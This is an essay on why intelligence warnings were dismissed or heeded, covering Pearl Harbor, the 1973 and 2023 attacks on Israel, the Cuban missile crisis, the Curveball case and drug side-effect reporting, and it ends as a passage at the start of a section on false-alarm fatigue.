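The best-known explanation of the surprise at Pearl Harbor comes from RAND Corporation researcher Roberta Wohlstetter, in her book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) sums it up as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. She used *signal* to mean evidence that points to a particular danger, and *noise* to mean all the other material that reaches an analyst, including irrelevant or outdated reports and evidence of something else. Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of signals but far more noise. After the attack, people lost interest in the noise, and the signals became easy to see.

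Some of the noise was good intelligence about other targets. On 27 November 1941 the Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", and analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. Japan did invade Malaya, within hours of bombing Pearl Harbor, but every report that pointed there had also made Hawaii seem safer.

Japan added to the noise by sending false messages from stations on land while its carriers kept radio silence. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, took the lack of radio traffic as evidence that nothing unusual was happening and assumed the carriers were still in home waters.

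The last warning came at 7:02 on the morning of the attack, when two privates operating a radar set saw a group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty told them to disregard it because American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland. The bombers were indeed due, so his explanation was reasonable, but according to Copple he did not try to radio the aircraft to check whether they were friendly. With less than an hour left, a check might not have saved many ships, but it would have taken very little effort.

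### October 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had considered war very unlikely because of a set of assumptions known as "the Concept". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) explains that analysts assumed Egypt would not try to recapture the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power to support a major ground attack, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They concluded that neither country would go to war for several years.

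The Concept was a sensible reading of good information about what Egypt's leaders had once believed. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war, which did not require long-range bombers. His army would seize a limited strip of land, protected by ground-based air defences, and he would then press for negotiations. Israel's director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, kept watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a great bombing campaign that Egypt no longer intended to carry out.

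Egypt also gave Israeli analysts a harmless explanation for what they saw. Starting in the late 1960s, it held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal in which its troops practised an invasion. If an army gathers by the canal every year, its arrival is almost as likely in a year of peace as in a year of war, and analysts are right to treat it as weak evidence. About a week before the attack, Egypt called up reservists for the latest exercise, then announced it had released 20,000 of them. Israel needed about two days to call up its own reserves, so Egypt only had to create a little doubt at the right moment rather than convince Israel that all was well.

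Some of the evidence did not fit a training exercise. On the night of 4 October, Israeli intelligence learned that the Soviet Union was removing its advisers' families from Syria, which an exercise would not usually prompt. Zeira later testified that the news had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it, but he held to the Concept and interpreted the news through it.

#### The alert in May

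Israel prepared for war in May 1973, when its commanders thought an attack more likely than they did in October, but no attack came. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) reports that this false alarm weakened the position of the chief of staff, David Elazar, who complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers because he had been wrong in May. In October he was right but failed to persuade his colleagues.

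This story is plausible, but Betts's source for Elazar's loss of credibility is a private communication from another scholar, Michael Handel, four years after the war. Historians also commonly say that the Concept gained credibility because another crisis had passed without a war. That would be a natural reaction, though the crisis confirmed the Concept less strongly than it seemed to. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim as saying that success in warning can look exactly like failure. If an attacker sees the defender preparing and cancels the attack, the prediction of an attack turns out false. If Israel's preparations helped discourage Egypt in May, the people who were blamed for calling for them deserved credit instead.

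Elazar still took precautions, whatever credibility he had lost. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes how he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines on 5 October, although Zeira considered war extremely unlikely. Taking a small precaution was sound, but this one proved far too small, partly because Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, failed to see how badly the regular army would struggle before the reserves arrived. They had underestimated the harm that missing an attack would cause, as well as the chance of missing one.

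The next morning Elazar proposed an air strike to forestall the attack. Dayan and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused because they feared the diplomatic consequences. Israel began calling up some of its reserves that morning, and the attack started just before two in the afternoon.

### 7 October 2023

On October 7, 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Israeli intelligence had already had a version of the attack plan for five years.

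The army called the plan "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that intelligence officers found an outline in 2018 and a much more detailed version in May 2022. The later version ran to about 40 pages. Hanauer and Connell describe a plan for Hamas to attack on a sabbath or Jewish holiday, use drones to disable cameras and communications, and then assault villages and army bases. The real attack followed this plan almost exactly.

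Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it showed what kind of force Hamas wanted to build one day. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had not considered it a realistic threat, according to the agency's own investigation (Michigan Public, 2025). The army also assumed that Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting a large war, a belief Hamas encouraged through deception.

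Israeli officers therefore believed that Hamas could not carry out the plan and did not want to. Each belief made it easier to explain away evidence against the other. Officers could dismiss Hamas's invasion training as posturing because they thought it wanted quiet, and dismiss its plan to start a war as unrealistic because they thought it was too weak. To test these beliefs properly, someone had to consider the drills and the plan together.

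#### The analyst and the observers

In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic eavesdropping unit, warned that elite Hamas battalions were training twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. The officer, whom Israeli reports call "V", said this was "preparation for the real thing". Several colleagues agreed with her. According to Hanauer and Connell, a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." The press account that Copple cites gives his words as "totally imaginative".

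Shortly before the attack, V wrote again to the intelligence chief of the army's Gaza Division and other senior officers. She compared her email to the blowing of a shofar, the ram's horn with which a biblical watchman warns his people, "because the sword is coming". A reader who knew nothing else about her might well have found this melodramatic. But she had also described specific drills that matched a particular document, and sceptical officers could have compared the two whatever they thought of her style.

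Young soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported that men in the uniforms of Hamas's elite force were drilling almost daily, practising attacks on replicas of villages and a tank, and flying drones along the fence. One observer said that people with maps were coming closer to the fence every week. Officers did not include these reports in their broader assessments.

In another case, officers waited for corroboration. A Shin Bet informant in Gaza warned of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, the last week of September. His managers considered him credible but expected that "we'll receive additional intelligence" if the danger was real. They did not pass his report up the chain of command.

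This policy is reasonable only if somebody is looking for the additional intelligence. In 2021 officials cut the number of people in Unit 8200 who worked on Gaza and stopped collecting there at night and on weekends. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios because it considered this wasted effort. The attackers used such radios and came early on a Saturday morning. Officers looked at Hamas less because they thought it was a small danger, and then took the lack of further evidence as a reason not to worry.

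The last sign came a few hours before the attack, when dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones, which would help them communicate inside Israel. Senior officers discussed this by telephone that night. Hamas had done the same in earlier exercises, so the preparation looked routine, as repeated preparations had in 1973. The officers decided it was probably another exercise and left the forces at the border as they were.

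#### What the reviews found

In November 2025, the Israeli army published a review by a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, that had examined 25 internal inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025) quotes the panel's summary as stating that the surprise "did not emerge from a vacuum or a lack of information", and that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" if officers had analysed it properly. The panel also listed a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall among the six main causes.

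According to Israel National News, the panel did not examine the political leadership, and it found that nobody had adequately investigated what happened to the plan. The army then asked another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate. Testimony to his committee, as reported by Ynetnews, suggests ordinary reasons for the failure. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, learned of the plan only after the attack. Some senior officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the 2018 version, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing the same idea for years. Officers in the operations directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 but took no new measures because they had no new intelligence.

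These findings come from the army's investigation of itself, and they are incomplete. Israel National News reported in July 2026 that Numa was still at work. Israel had not set up a state commission of inquiry by the third anniversary of the attack, and *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports critics' fears that evidence will be lost and testimony confused.

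### Did it matter who gave the warning?

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says a speaker suffers a *credibility deficit* when listeners believe her less than she deserves. Fricker focuses mainly on deficits caused by prejudice about who the speaker is, such as her sex or race. V and the border observers were women. Hanauer and Connell conclude that military intelligence had an excessively hierarchical culture, which led officials to stifle dissent, especially from female observers and analysts.

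Prejudice may well have made things worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because warnings from people with much more standing failed too. In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division told senior commanders that Hamas's invasion plan was the gravest threat their forces faced. The head of Egyptian intelligence reportedly called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu with a warning shortly before the attack, although Netanyahu's government denies it. To measure the effect of sex or rank, an investigator would need to compare how officers treated similar reports from women and men, and from junior and senior people.

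Some warnings may also not have reached the people accused of ignoring them. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) describes a Unit 8200 report on a Hamas exercise. The report warned that Hamas meant to take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior officials said they had shown it to their seniors and been ignored. Army sources said the unit had failed to draw clear conclusions and had not sent the report to the highest ranks. An intelligence officer in the Gaza Division found the report on 1 October and understood its importance, but discussed it only with other junior staff.

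Giving less weight to a junior person's opinion is sometimes reasonable. A soldier who watches one stretch of fence knows little about what Hamas's leaders want, but she knows better than any general what has changed there. Her superiors could have accepted her observations and disputed her interpretation, but they would then have had to find another explanation for the maps.

Fear can also keep people from reporting what they see. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a report by the October Council, a group that campaigns for a state inquiry. The report cites soldiers, border observers and security officials who say personnel are still afraid to raise warnings. The council is an interested party, but the army could fairly easily check its claim with an anonymous survey.

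### Are such failures inevitable?

Israel had tried hard to learn from 1973. A commission of inquiry recommended that intelligence services make more room for dissent, and military intelligence set up a "devil's advocate" unit to argue against the prevailing view. Israeli television has reported that the head of this unit warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Other teams, which the army formed that autumn to question its assumptions about Hamas, reported at the end of September that they largely agreed with the prevailing view.

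Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people's judgements are ambivalent, and reforms weaken over time. The usual remedies also create new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders stop listening or exhaust themselves with precautions. A devil's advocate has to object to everything, so the objections soon become a ritual. Betts thought the major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

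According to one story, a British official worked in the Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war, and he told them they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice", he said. If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time, but his forecasts were useless. An official can build a good record by dismissing every warning of a rare disaster.

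The political scientist Erik Dahl is less pessimistic. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compares failures with cases in which a warning worked, and finds that success requires a precise warning and a leader who is willing to listen. General warnings that an enemy is dangerous are surprisingly common before major attacks, but they rarely help a commander decide what to do. Warnings about who will attack, where, when and how are harder to get and much more useful.

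Dahl's favourite contrast is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway, six months later. American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF", and suspected that this was Midway. To check, they had the base there report in an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down. Soon they intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the result and sent his carriers to wait for the attackers. His intelligence officer, Edward Layton, had lost track of the Japanese carriers in December.

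Midway is encouraging because the codebreakers used a simple test to make a vague warning precise. A weakness of Dahl's argument is that it is easy to call a leader receptive after he has listened to a warning that proved right. A leader who is receptive to every warning will also act on the false ones, and he cannot use Dahl's argument to tell true warnings from false ones beforehand. Jericho Wall also does not fit the two conditions neatly. It was extremely precise about how Hamas would attack but gave no year, so officers could always believe that they had more time.

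Copple thinks the habit of waiting for certainty is dangerous. American military planners distinguish ambiguous warning, such as unusual troop movements, from unambiguous warning, which is supposed to arrive in the last days before a war. Copple once watched a group of officers argue for more than 90 minutes about how to define "unambiguous warning", and they disagreed more at the end than at the start. She therefore wants planners to prepare to act on ambiguous warning, based on what an adversary is ready to do.

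Israeli political and military leaders defended themselves by saying that nobody had warned them of an "imminent planned invasion". Harding considers that standard impossibly high for any intelligence service. Precautions that take little money or effort should also require far less warning than that.

Acting on an ambiguous warning is harder when the precaution is expensive. Israel could not call up its reserves every time Egypt held an exercise. Elazar's response in 1973 suggests taking small measures when an attack seems unlikely and larger ones as the evidence grows. It also shows that the small measures have to be enough for the country to survive until the larger ones are ready.

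Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is Copple's example of a warning system that worked. American and British intelligence warned of the attack three months before it began. Russian troops then massed near the border, and a few days before the invasion they set up field hospitals. The hospitals were better evidence of a coming attack than the troops were, because an army on exercise has less use for them than an army about to fight. Even so, Germany and France were caught off guard because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

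### The warnings that nobody remembers

Anyone who reads about these cases already knows how they ended. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not heard it. Similarly, a reader who knows about 7 October will find it hard to see Jericho Wall as it looked in 2022, when it was one document among many and most officers were worried about rockets, Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah.

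The choice of cases is also a problem, because historians mostly study warnings that were dismissed and came true. They less often study dismissed warnings that proved false, or warnings that were heeded, whether or not they came true.

| | The attack came | No attack came |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders acted on the warning | Midway, 1942 | Israel, May 1973 (a false alarm, or perhaps an attack that the alert discouraged) |
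| Leaders dismissed the warning | Pearl Harbor; Israel, October 1973 and October 2023 | Probably the most common result, but seldom recorded |

Nobody can tell how often dismissed warnings prove right without also counting the dismissed warnings that proved wrong, which belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. Copple writes that for every success like Ukraine there have been dozens of failures like Pearl Harbor, but this comparison leaves out all the warnings that proved wrong, whether heeded or dismissed. Some successes also go unnoticed, because an attacker who gives up rarely announces it. Ynetnews reports that Hamas came close to carrying out its Jericho Wall plan at least twice before the October 2023 attack, and that Israeli intelligence did not notice at the time. Other press reports say that Israel did react on one of these occasions, that Hamas called off the attack when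 it saw the army move, and that the army then dismissed the episode as a false alarm. If those reports are true, the officers who raised the alarm were right but could not prove it.

The missing cases matter especially for low-credibility signs. In 1941 a diplomat called the warning "fantastic", and in 2023 an officer called one "imaginary". But officers may describe nearly every warning of a surprise attack this way, true or false. If so, the description doesn't help distinguish true warnings from false ones, just as a melodramatic tone doesn't when both kinds share it. These two examples would then give people no reason to take fantastic warnings more seriously.

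The three failures are better evidence of how people reason when they dismiss a warning. Naval intelligence used the positions of ships to rule out a plan. Zeira kept a theory about Egypt after finding something it did not explain. The Shin Bet waited for further reports from a place Israel had stopped watching closely. Each was a mistake given what people knew at the time, and would have been one even if no attack had followed.

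To find out whether it dismisses too many warnings, an intelligence service would have to look at an ordinary year. It could take a random sample of the reports its officers set aside and check which ones proved true. Cuba in 1962 is one of the few cases in which anyone has had both true and false reports to compare, because analysts later went back through thousands of reports of Soviet missiles, most of them false. Experiments on repeated false alarms can also help, since they include the alarms after which nothing happened.

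## How can true reports be found among thousands of false ones?

In September 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly moving nuclear missiles into Cuba. Agents and refugees had been reporting Soviet missiles there for more than two years, and every earlier report of a long-range missile had been wrong. CIA analysts still picked out a few true reports within about three weeks of the first sighting, and on 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles.

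### Two years of false reports

*CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962) reviewed the agency's work for its director a month after the discovery of Soviet missiles there. Lehman counted 211 reports from before 1962 of missile activity in Cuba, all of them either false or mistaken about what the observer had seen. Reports of Soviet weapons, including intercontinental missiles, began before the Soviet Union had sent Cuba any weapons.

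In a letter to President Kennedy, reproduced in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, the agency's director, John McCone, wrote that his staff had analysed about 3,500 agent and refugee reports and found eight that were, in retrospect, reasonably valid signs of the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, notes that many writers on the crisis blame the CIA's agents for about 3,500 inaccurate missile reports in 1961 and 1962. These writers have probably misunderstood the figure, because McCone did not write that all 3,500 reports were about missiles.

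CIA's *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962), by the agency's inspector general, appears to describe the same search. The searchers read about 1,700 reports from the agency's clandestine service and 1,800 from the office that questioned refugees, on every aspect of Cuban affairs. Only 85 reports from the critical weeks between 23 August and 14 October concerned suspected missile activity, and the inspector general also singled out eight of these as especially significant. Those eight were about one in 440 of all the reports read, but about one in eleven of the missile reports from those weeks, which are much better odds for a searcher.

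Analysts were right to reject the earlier reports of long-range missiles. The first ship that probably carried equipment for them docked on 7 or 8 September, so nobody could have seen such a missile in Cuba before then. Keeley therefore thinks it unfair to judge the agents by what they reported earlier in the year.

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sent other missiles to Cuba, mainly anti-aircraft ones. Many witnesses described these accurately, but few could tell one kind of missile from another. Lehman compared the effect to a smoke screen. Once analysts knew about the anti-aircraft missiles, they could plausibly attribute almost any new sighting to them, even a sighting of a more dangerous missile.

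Soviet intelligence also took advantage of the false reports. According to Clark (2021), it passed accurate details of the deployment to Cuban exile groups in the United States because it knew that American analysts distrusted those groups. The analysts dismissed the stream of reports that followed, a few of which were true. An enemy can therefore use a distrusted source to make people disbelieve the truth.

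### The convoys

On the night of 12 September, someone who later fled to the United States saw 20 Soviet trucks pulling trailers through Havana. The trailers were 65 to 70 feet long and carried canvas-covered objects. Interrogators at a centre near Miami, where the CIA and other agencies questioned refugees, obtained a description and sketches that matched photographs of the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile. The CIA circulated the report on 21 September.

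The length was the most useful detail. An SS-4 was about 20 metres (66 feet) long, while the anti-aircraft missile was about 10 metres long. An untrained witness might easily confuse their shapes, but is less likely to report a trailer as twice its actual length. The CIA later calculated that the Soviet Union had shipped each long-range missile in a package about 68 feet long.

A second refugee had seen an escorted convoy carrying huge canvas-covered tubes towards San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on the night of 17 September. This report reached the CIA on 27 September. Analysts tentatively concluded that both refugees had seen the same convoy. The five days between the sightings make that doubtful, but two similar convoys would have been at least as worrying as one. The second report gave the direction of travel, so the analysts now knew roughly where to look.

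The two witnesses had apparently not spoken to each other, but their reports were not fully independent. Both came through the same centre, where an interrogator who had heard the first story could have led the second witness towards it.

A third report helped to narrow the search. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes a message in secret writing from a Cuban "observer agent", the lowest rank of agent. The message gave coordinates for a mountainous area near San Cristóbal where "very secret and important work" was under way. CIA officers used it to mark a four-sided area on a map. They then asked a colonel at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, to request a flight over the area, because they feared the White House would discount a request from the CIA.

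The most dramatic report was less useful. On 9 September Fidel Castro's personal pilot boasted that Cuba had many mobile ramps for intermediate-range rockets and that the Americans "don't know what is awaiting them". He was well placed to know, and the report was broadly right, but Lehman considered it too general to help choose a target for aerial photography. It gave no location for the ramps.

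Between 1 and 3 October, analysts prepared a card asking for photographs of an area bounded by four towns and naming the SS-4 as the missile to look for. It replaced one they had written a few days earlier from a vague report of "Russians building a rocket base". On 9 October the committee that oversaw secret operations in Cuba recommended a flight over the area, and Kennedy approved it. An air force officer had put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six, though Holland thinks the estimate probably referred to a longer flight. Bad weather and preparations delayed the mission until 14 October. The pilot took 928 photographs in six minutes, and an analyst identified the missiles the next day.

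McCone later denied that the plane's route was chosen because anyone suspected missiles there. But according to Lehman's record, the first recommendation at the meeting of 9 October was for a flight over "the suspect" missile site. Still, McCone had been pressing for wider coverage of Cuba for other reasons, and without that pressure the reports might not have been enough to prompt the flight.

### The photograph rule

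The CIA had been comparing reports from Cuba with aerial photographs for about two years. Between May and October 1962, the national centre for interpreting such photographs published its findings on 138 reports. Only three described missile activity unrelated to anti-aircraft or coastal defence missiles, and the photographs contradicted all three. In August, refugees' reports led analysts to suspect four farms near Sagua la Grande. Two days later, a flight found an anti-aircraft site nearby that seemed to explain the reports.

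In mid-August this sensible habit became a rule. Lehman reports that analysts received a spoken order not to publish anything about the construction of missile bases until they had checked it with the photograph centre. The inspector general found that McCone had only asked for a thorough check, and that his request became a ban as people passed it on. The chief analyst on Cuba understood that he could not publish anything that might be verified by photographs until it had been. McCone read a draft of this finding and commented that it "sounds like an excuse".

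The rule probably spared Kennedy many false alarms. Between mid-August and mid-October the analysts asked the centre in writing about 25 reports that might have concerned offensive weapons, and asked about many more by telephone. Each time, the centre either found nothing or had no suitable photographs. A clear photograph of an empty field is good evidence against a report of a missile there, but the lack of a photograph is not evidence either way. The rule kept the report out of print in both cases.

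This mattered much more once the flights became rare. On 10 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected to a CIA plan for long flights over Cuba. The Soviet Union had recently protested about a U-2 in its airspace, China had just brought down another, and the new anti-aircraft missiles might destroy a third. Officials agreed on four shorter flights that avoided known missile sites. Clouds delayed the flights, which took 26 days to complete, and no plane photographed the San Cristóbal area between 29 August and 14 October.

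Secrecy rules kept most of the analysts from learning where the planes were going, so they did not know that the photographs they wanted were not coming. Lehman thinks they might have put off publishing from day to day, hoping the photographs would arrive.

A second ban makes it hard to measure how much harm the photograph rule did. In early September the White House forbade the intelligence agencies to publish anything about offensive weapons in Cuba without permission, because a leak could have forced Kennedy to act. The ban exempted the president's daily bulletin, but its writers took most of their Cuban material from a publication that the ban did cover. Lehman estimates that without this ban, Kennedy might have learned of suspicious activity around San Cristóbal at most slightly more than a week earlier. Another 7 to 10 days passed between when the analysts linked the two convoy reports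 and when the committee met, a delay he attributes to cumbersome paperwork.

McCone officially concluded that the delay was not critical, since earlier photographs would not have been strong enough to win allied support for action. Holland argues that the missiles were found only just in time, and that another week or ten days of delay might have left Kennedy facing some that were ready to fire. McCone's conclusion deserves some suspicion, because Holland describes him as going along with the administration's story that the discovery came as early as it reasonably could. Still, freer rules would not have saved the whole month, because missile equipment reached San Cristóbal only around 17 September and the weather was often too bad for photography.

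#### "We do not believe him"

The inspector general gives a smaller example of analysts weakening a true report. On 2 October the CIA circulated a source's account of Soviet personnel unloading rockets "more than 20 meters long" at the port of Mariel on 19 September. Headquarters added a comment that the source had more likely seen anti-aircraft missiles, which were half that length.

Headquarters had no evidence about the cargo beyond the source's report, only an official estimate that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba and photographs taken three weeks before the sighting. A reader who already knew about the estimate would count the same doubt twice, once in his own judgement and once in the comment. The inspector general paraphrased the result as "This is what our source says he saw; we do not believe him". He found no other comment of this kind, and thought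 the officers who wrote the reports had generally been objective.

Some officers dismissed the reports because of their stranger details. One complained of stories about Africans in Cuba with bones in their noses. The inspector general could find only three reports that mentioned Africans, all from untested sources repeating what they had heard, and the oddest detail he quoted from them was earrings. Another officer thought such a bizarre detail made the reports more credible. Neither officer seems to have had evidence about whether strange details were more common in false reports or in true ones.

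### Were the agents any good?

Keeley, a CIA historian, argues that the agents "could not have performed much better". He writes that they began reporting large missiles within days of their arrival, but that secret writing was slow and the Cuban authorities had locked down the island. The inspector general found an average delay of about 19 days between a sighting and the report in Washington. Keeley also argues that the agents discovered the missiles and the U-2 merely confirmed them.

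Keeley credits agents with both convoy sightings, but Lehman and the inspector general, writing within weeks of the events, attribute them to refugees. If they are right, the two best reports came from people who happened to leave Cuba after seeing something important, which weakens Keeley's case. The observer agent near San Cristóbal is better evidence for his view.

The president's board of outside intelligence advisers was much less impressed. In February 1963 it called agent coverage in Cuba inadequate and thought this had contributed substantially to the failure to recognise the danger sooner. It also criticised analysts for failing to put the available signs together. It listed 35 examples, but acknowledged that it had chosen them with hindsight from a great volume of reports, some plainly wrong.

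In *Two Witnesses for the Defense*, the CIA analysts Munson and Southard reply to a colleague who thought that analysts should have believed the clandestine reports about Cuba. One of the two had taken part in a study of more than 14,000 of these reports. They argue that most were impossible to judge without other evidence, and that even afterwards nobody could reconstruct the missile deployment from the reports alone. In their view, analysts had to weigh each report's credentials rather than count how many reports agreed, because going by the majority would have led them to conclude that missiles were in Cuba years before they arrived. They add that analysts had not ignored the doubtful reports, which were part of the reason for the reconnaissance flights.

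### Curveball

Forty years later, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. An Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, and whom the Americans knew as "Curveball", told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003, but they did not exist. *Report to the President* (2005), by a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, found that Curveball was the source of nearly everything the United States thought it knew about them.

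Curveball's almost 100 reports were detailed and technically plausible, but they all came from one man, so they could all be false for the same reason. The Pentagon's human intelligence service passed them on without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. German officials would not let the Americans question him, and only one American met him before the war.

Other sources appeared to support him but added very little. The DIA had already warned in 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, yet the official estimate and Powell's speech still used that source's claims.

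Analysts could also check Curveball's story against satellite images of a site he had described. The images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. Analysts suggested the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them. That was possible, but if they would have counted a clear route as support for his story, they could not dismiss a blocked one and still use the images to test it. After the war, investigators found that he had lost his job years before some of the events he claimed to know about, and had been abroad during an accident he said he had witnessed.

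American analysts in 1962 thought the Soviet Union would not risk putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and those in 2002 thought Iraq was hiding weapons. Both groups held evidence that contradicted their view to a higher standard than evidence that supported it.

### Grading the reports

The Admiralty Code, the two-part grading system that NATO uses, would not have helped analysts pick out the best reports from Cuba. Munson and Southard looked up ten reports that their colleague considered signs of the deployment. Three were graded F3 (source of unknown reliability, information possibly true), two were graded F6 (reliability and truth both unknown), and five had no grade.

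These grades were justified, since most refugees had no track record as sources. But they did not help an analyst choose between a refugee with a sketch of a 65-foot trailer and one who had heard about a rocket base. The scale for information mostly measures how well a report fits what analysts already know, so the first true report of something unexpected will tend to score badly.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that labels such as "usually reliable" have no agreed meaning, so two officers may use the same grade for different degrees of trust. They also object that the code treats reliability as a fixed property of a source, although someone may know a great deal about lorries and nothing about missiles, and that it gives little help when a good source reports something improbable. In an experiment, Samet (1975) found that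 American army officers relied more on the information's grade than on the source's when they estimated whether a report was true, and that the officers differed widely from one another in how they interpreted the grades.

Irwin and Mandel favour giving a numerical probability that the information is accurate. This would make disagreements visible and let a service later compare the numbers with what happened, but it would not improve a poorly informed officer's judgement. With Curveball, a mistaken "90%" might even have looked more scientific than a mistaken B2 rating.

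### Suspected side effects

Drug regulators often deal with doubtful reports. A doctor may suspect that a pill made a patient ill because the illness began after the patient took it. Most such reports prove nothing by themselves, because people also fall ill without taking pills. Regulators still ask doctors to report suspicions without waiting for proof, and then look for patterns across the reports.

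The modern systems grew out of the thalidomide disaster. In 1961 an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy had severe abnormalities, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general. He then asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing. His short letter is a good example of how to report a suspicion because it compared his cases with the normal rate and asked for independent reports.

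McBride's later career also shows why a good record is not enough. He campaigned against another drug for pregnant women, and in 1993 an Australian tribunal found that he had falsified research related to it.

Regulators now use software to search for clusters. One common measure, the *proportional reporting ratio*, compares a drug's reports with those for all other drugs. If *a* of a drug's reports mention a certain reaction and *b* do not, while *c* of the reports for other drugs mention it and *d* do not, then

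ratio = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Suppose that 20 of a new drug's 400 reports mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports for other drugs. Liver failure then appears in 5% of the new drug's reports and 1% of the others, a ratio of 5. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed looking more closely when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

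A high ratio is only a reason to investigate. The calculation doesn't include people who took the drug and stayed well, so it cannot show how common the reaction is. Publicity can also distort the ratio, because doctors who have just read about liver failure are more likely to look for it and report it.

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up 52 first reports of suspected reactions 18 years after four leading medical journals published them in 1963. Of the 47 that were anecdotes rather than formal studies, he judged 35, about three quarters, to be clearly correct.

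This high success rate doesn't apply to every report that reaches a regulator, because a doctor had examined each of these patients and an editor had chosen each report from many others. Doctors can also sometimes test a suspicion by stopping the drug to see whether the patient recovers, and occasionally by giving it again. Nobody had filtered the rumours from Cuba in this way.

Later work found that reports often receive no follow-up. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke et al., 2006) examined 63 suspected reactions that five journals had published in 1997. About 83% had received no further detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three. Because most of the other 60 had never been evaluated in detail, the lack of support does not show that they were false alarms.

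### What made a report useful

Four features helped separate the useful reports from the rest: specific detail, a source with access to the facts, independent support, and a way to check whether the report was true.

| Report | Detail | Access | Independent support | Decisive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy in Havana | Length of the trailers, sketches | Saw it | A second refugee | Photographs of the area |
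| Castro's pilot | No location | Probably good | Other reports, but none about the same place | None possible without a location |
| Curveball | Plentiful | Partly invented | Weak, and partly fabricated | Satellite images, which analysts explained away |
| McBride on thalidomide | Rates with and without the drug | Treated the patients | Other doctors | Comparison with more births |

Detail is the easiest of the four to fake, and Curveball gave more of it than anyone. Detail did help in Cuba, because a trailer's length could distinguish between two weapons and the pilot could use a place name to decide where to fly.

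Whether a source had access to what they report is a separate question from whether they are generally reliable. The refugee in Havana had no track record as a source and didn't need one, because the only question was what he or she had seen on one night. Curveball's employment and travel could similarly have been checked to see whether he had been where he said he was.

To find out whether reports are independent, analysts need to trace each one to the person who first made it. This is tedious and easy to skip when the reports agree with what the analysts already believe.

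A decisive check can make up for weakness in the other three, but only if someone carries it out and accepts an unwelcome answer. In the Cuban case, analysts knew by early October which photograph they needed, but more than ten days passed before the plane reached the site.

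## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

CIA analysts kept reading reports of missiles in Cuba after two years in which every report of a long-range missile had been wrong. Other people might have succumbed to *false-alarm fatigue*, which means responding more slowly, more weakly or not at all after many false alarms. It is often used to explain why people failed to act on a warning that proved right. After the 2025 Texas floods, Gizmodo suggested that warning fatigue might have raised the death toll. This is plausible but hard to test, because the people whose reasons for not responding matter most died in the floods.

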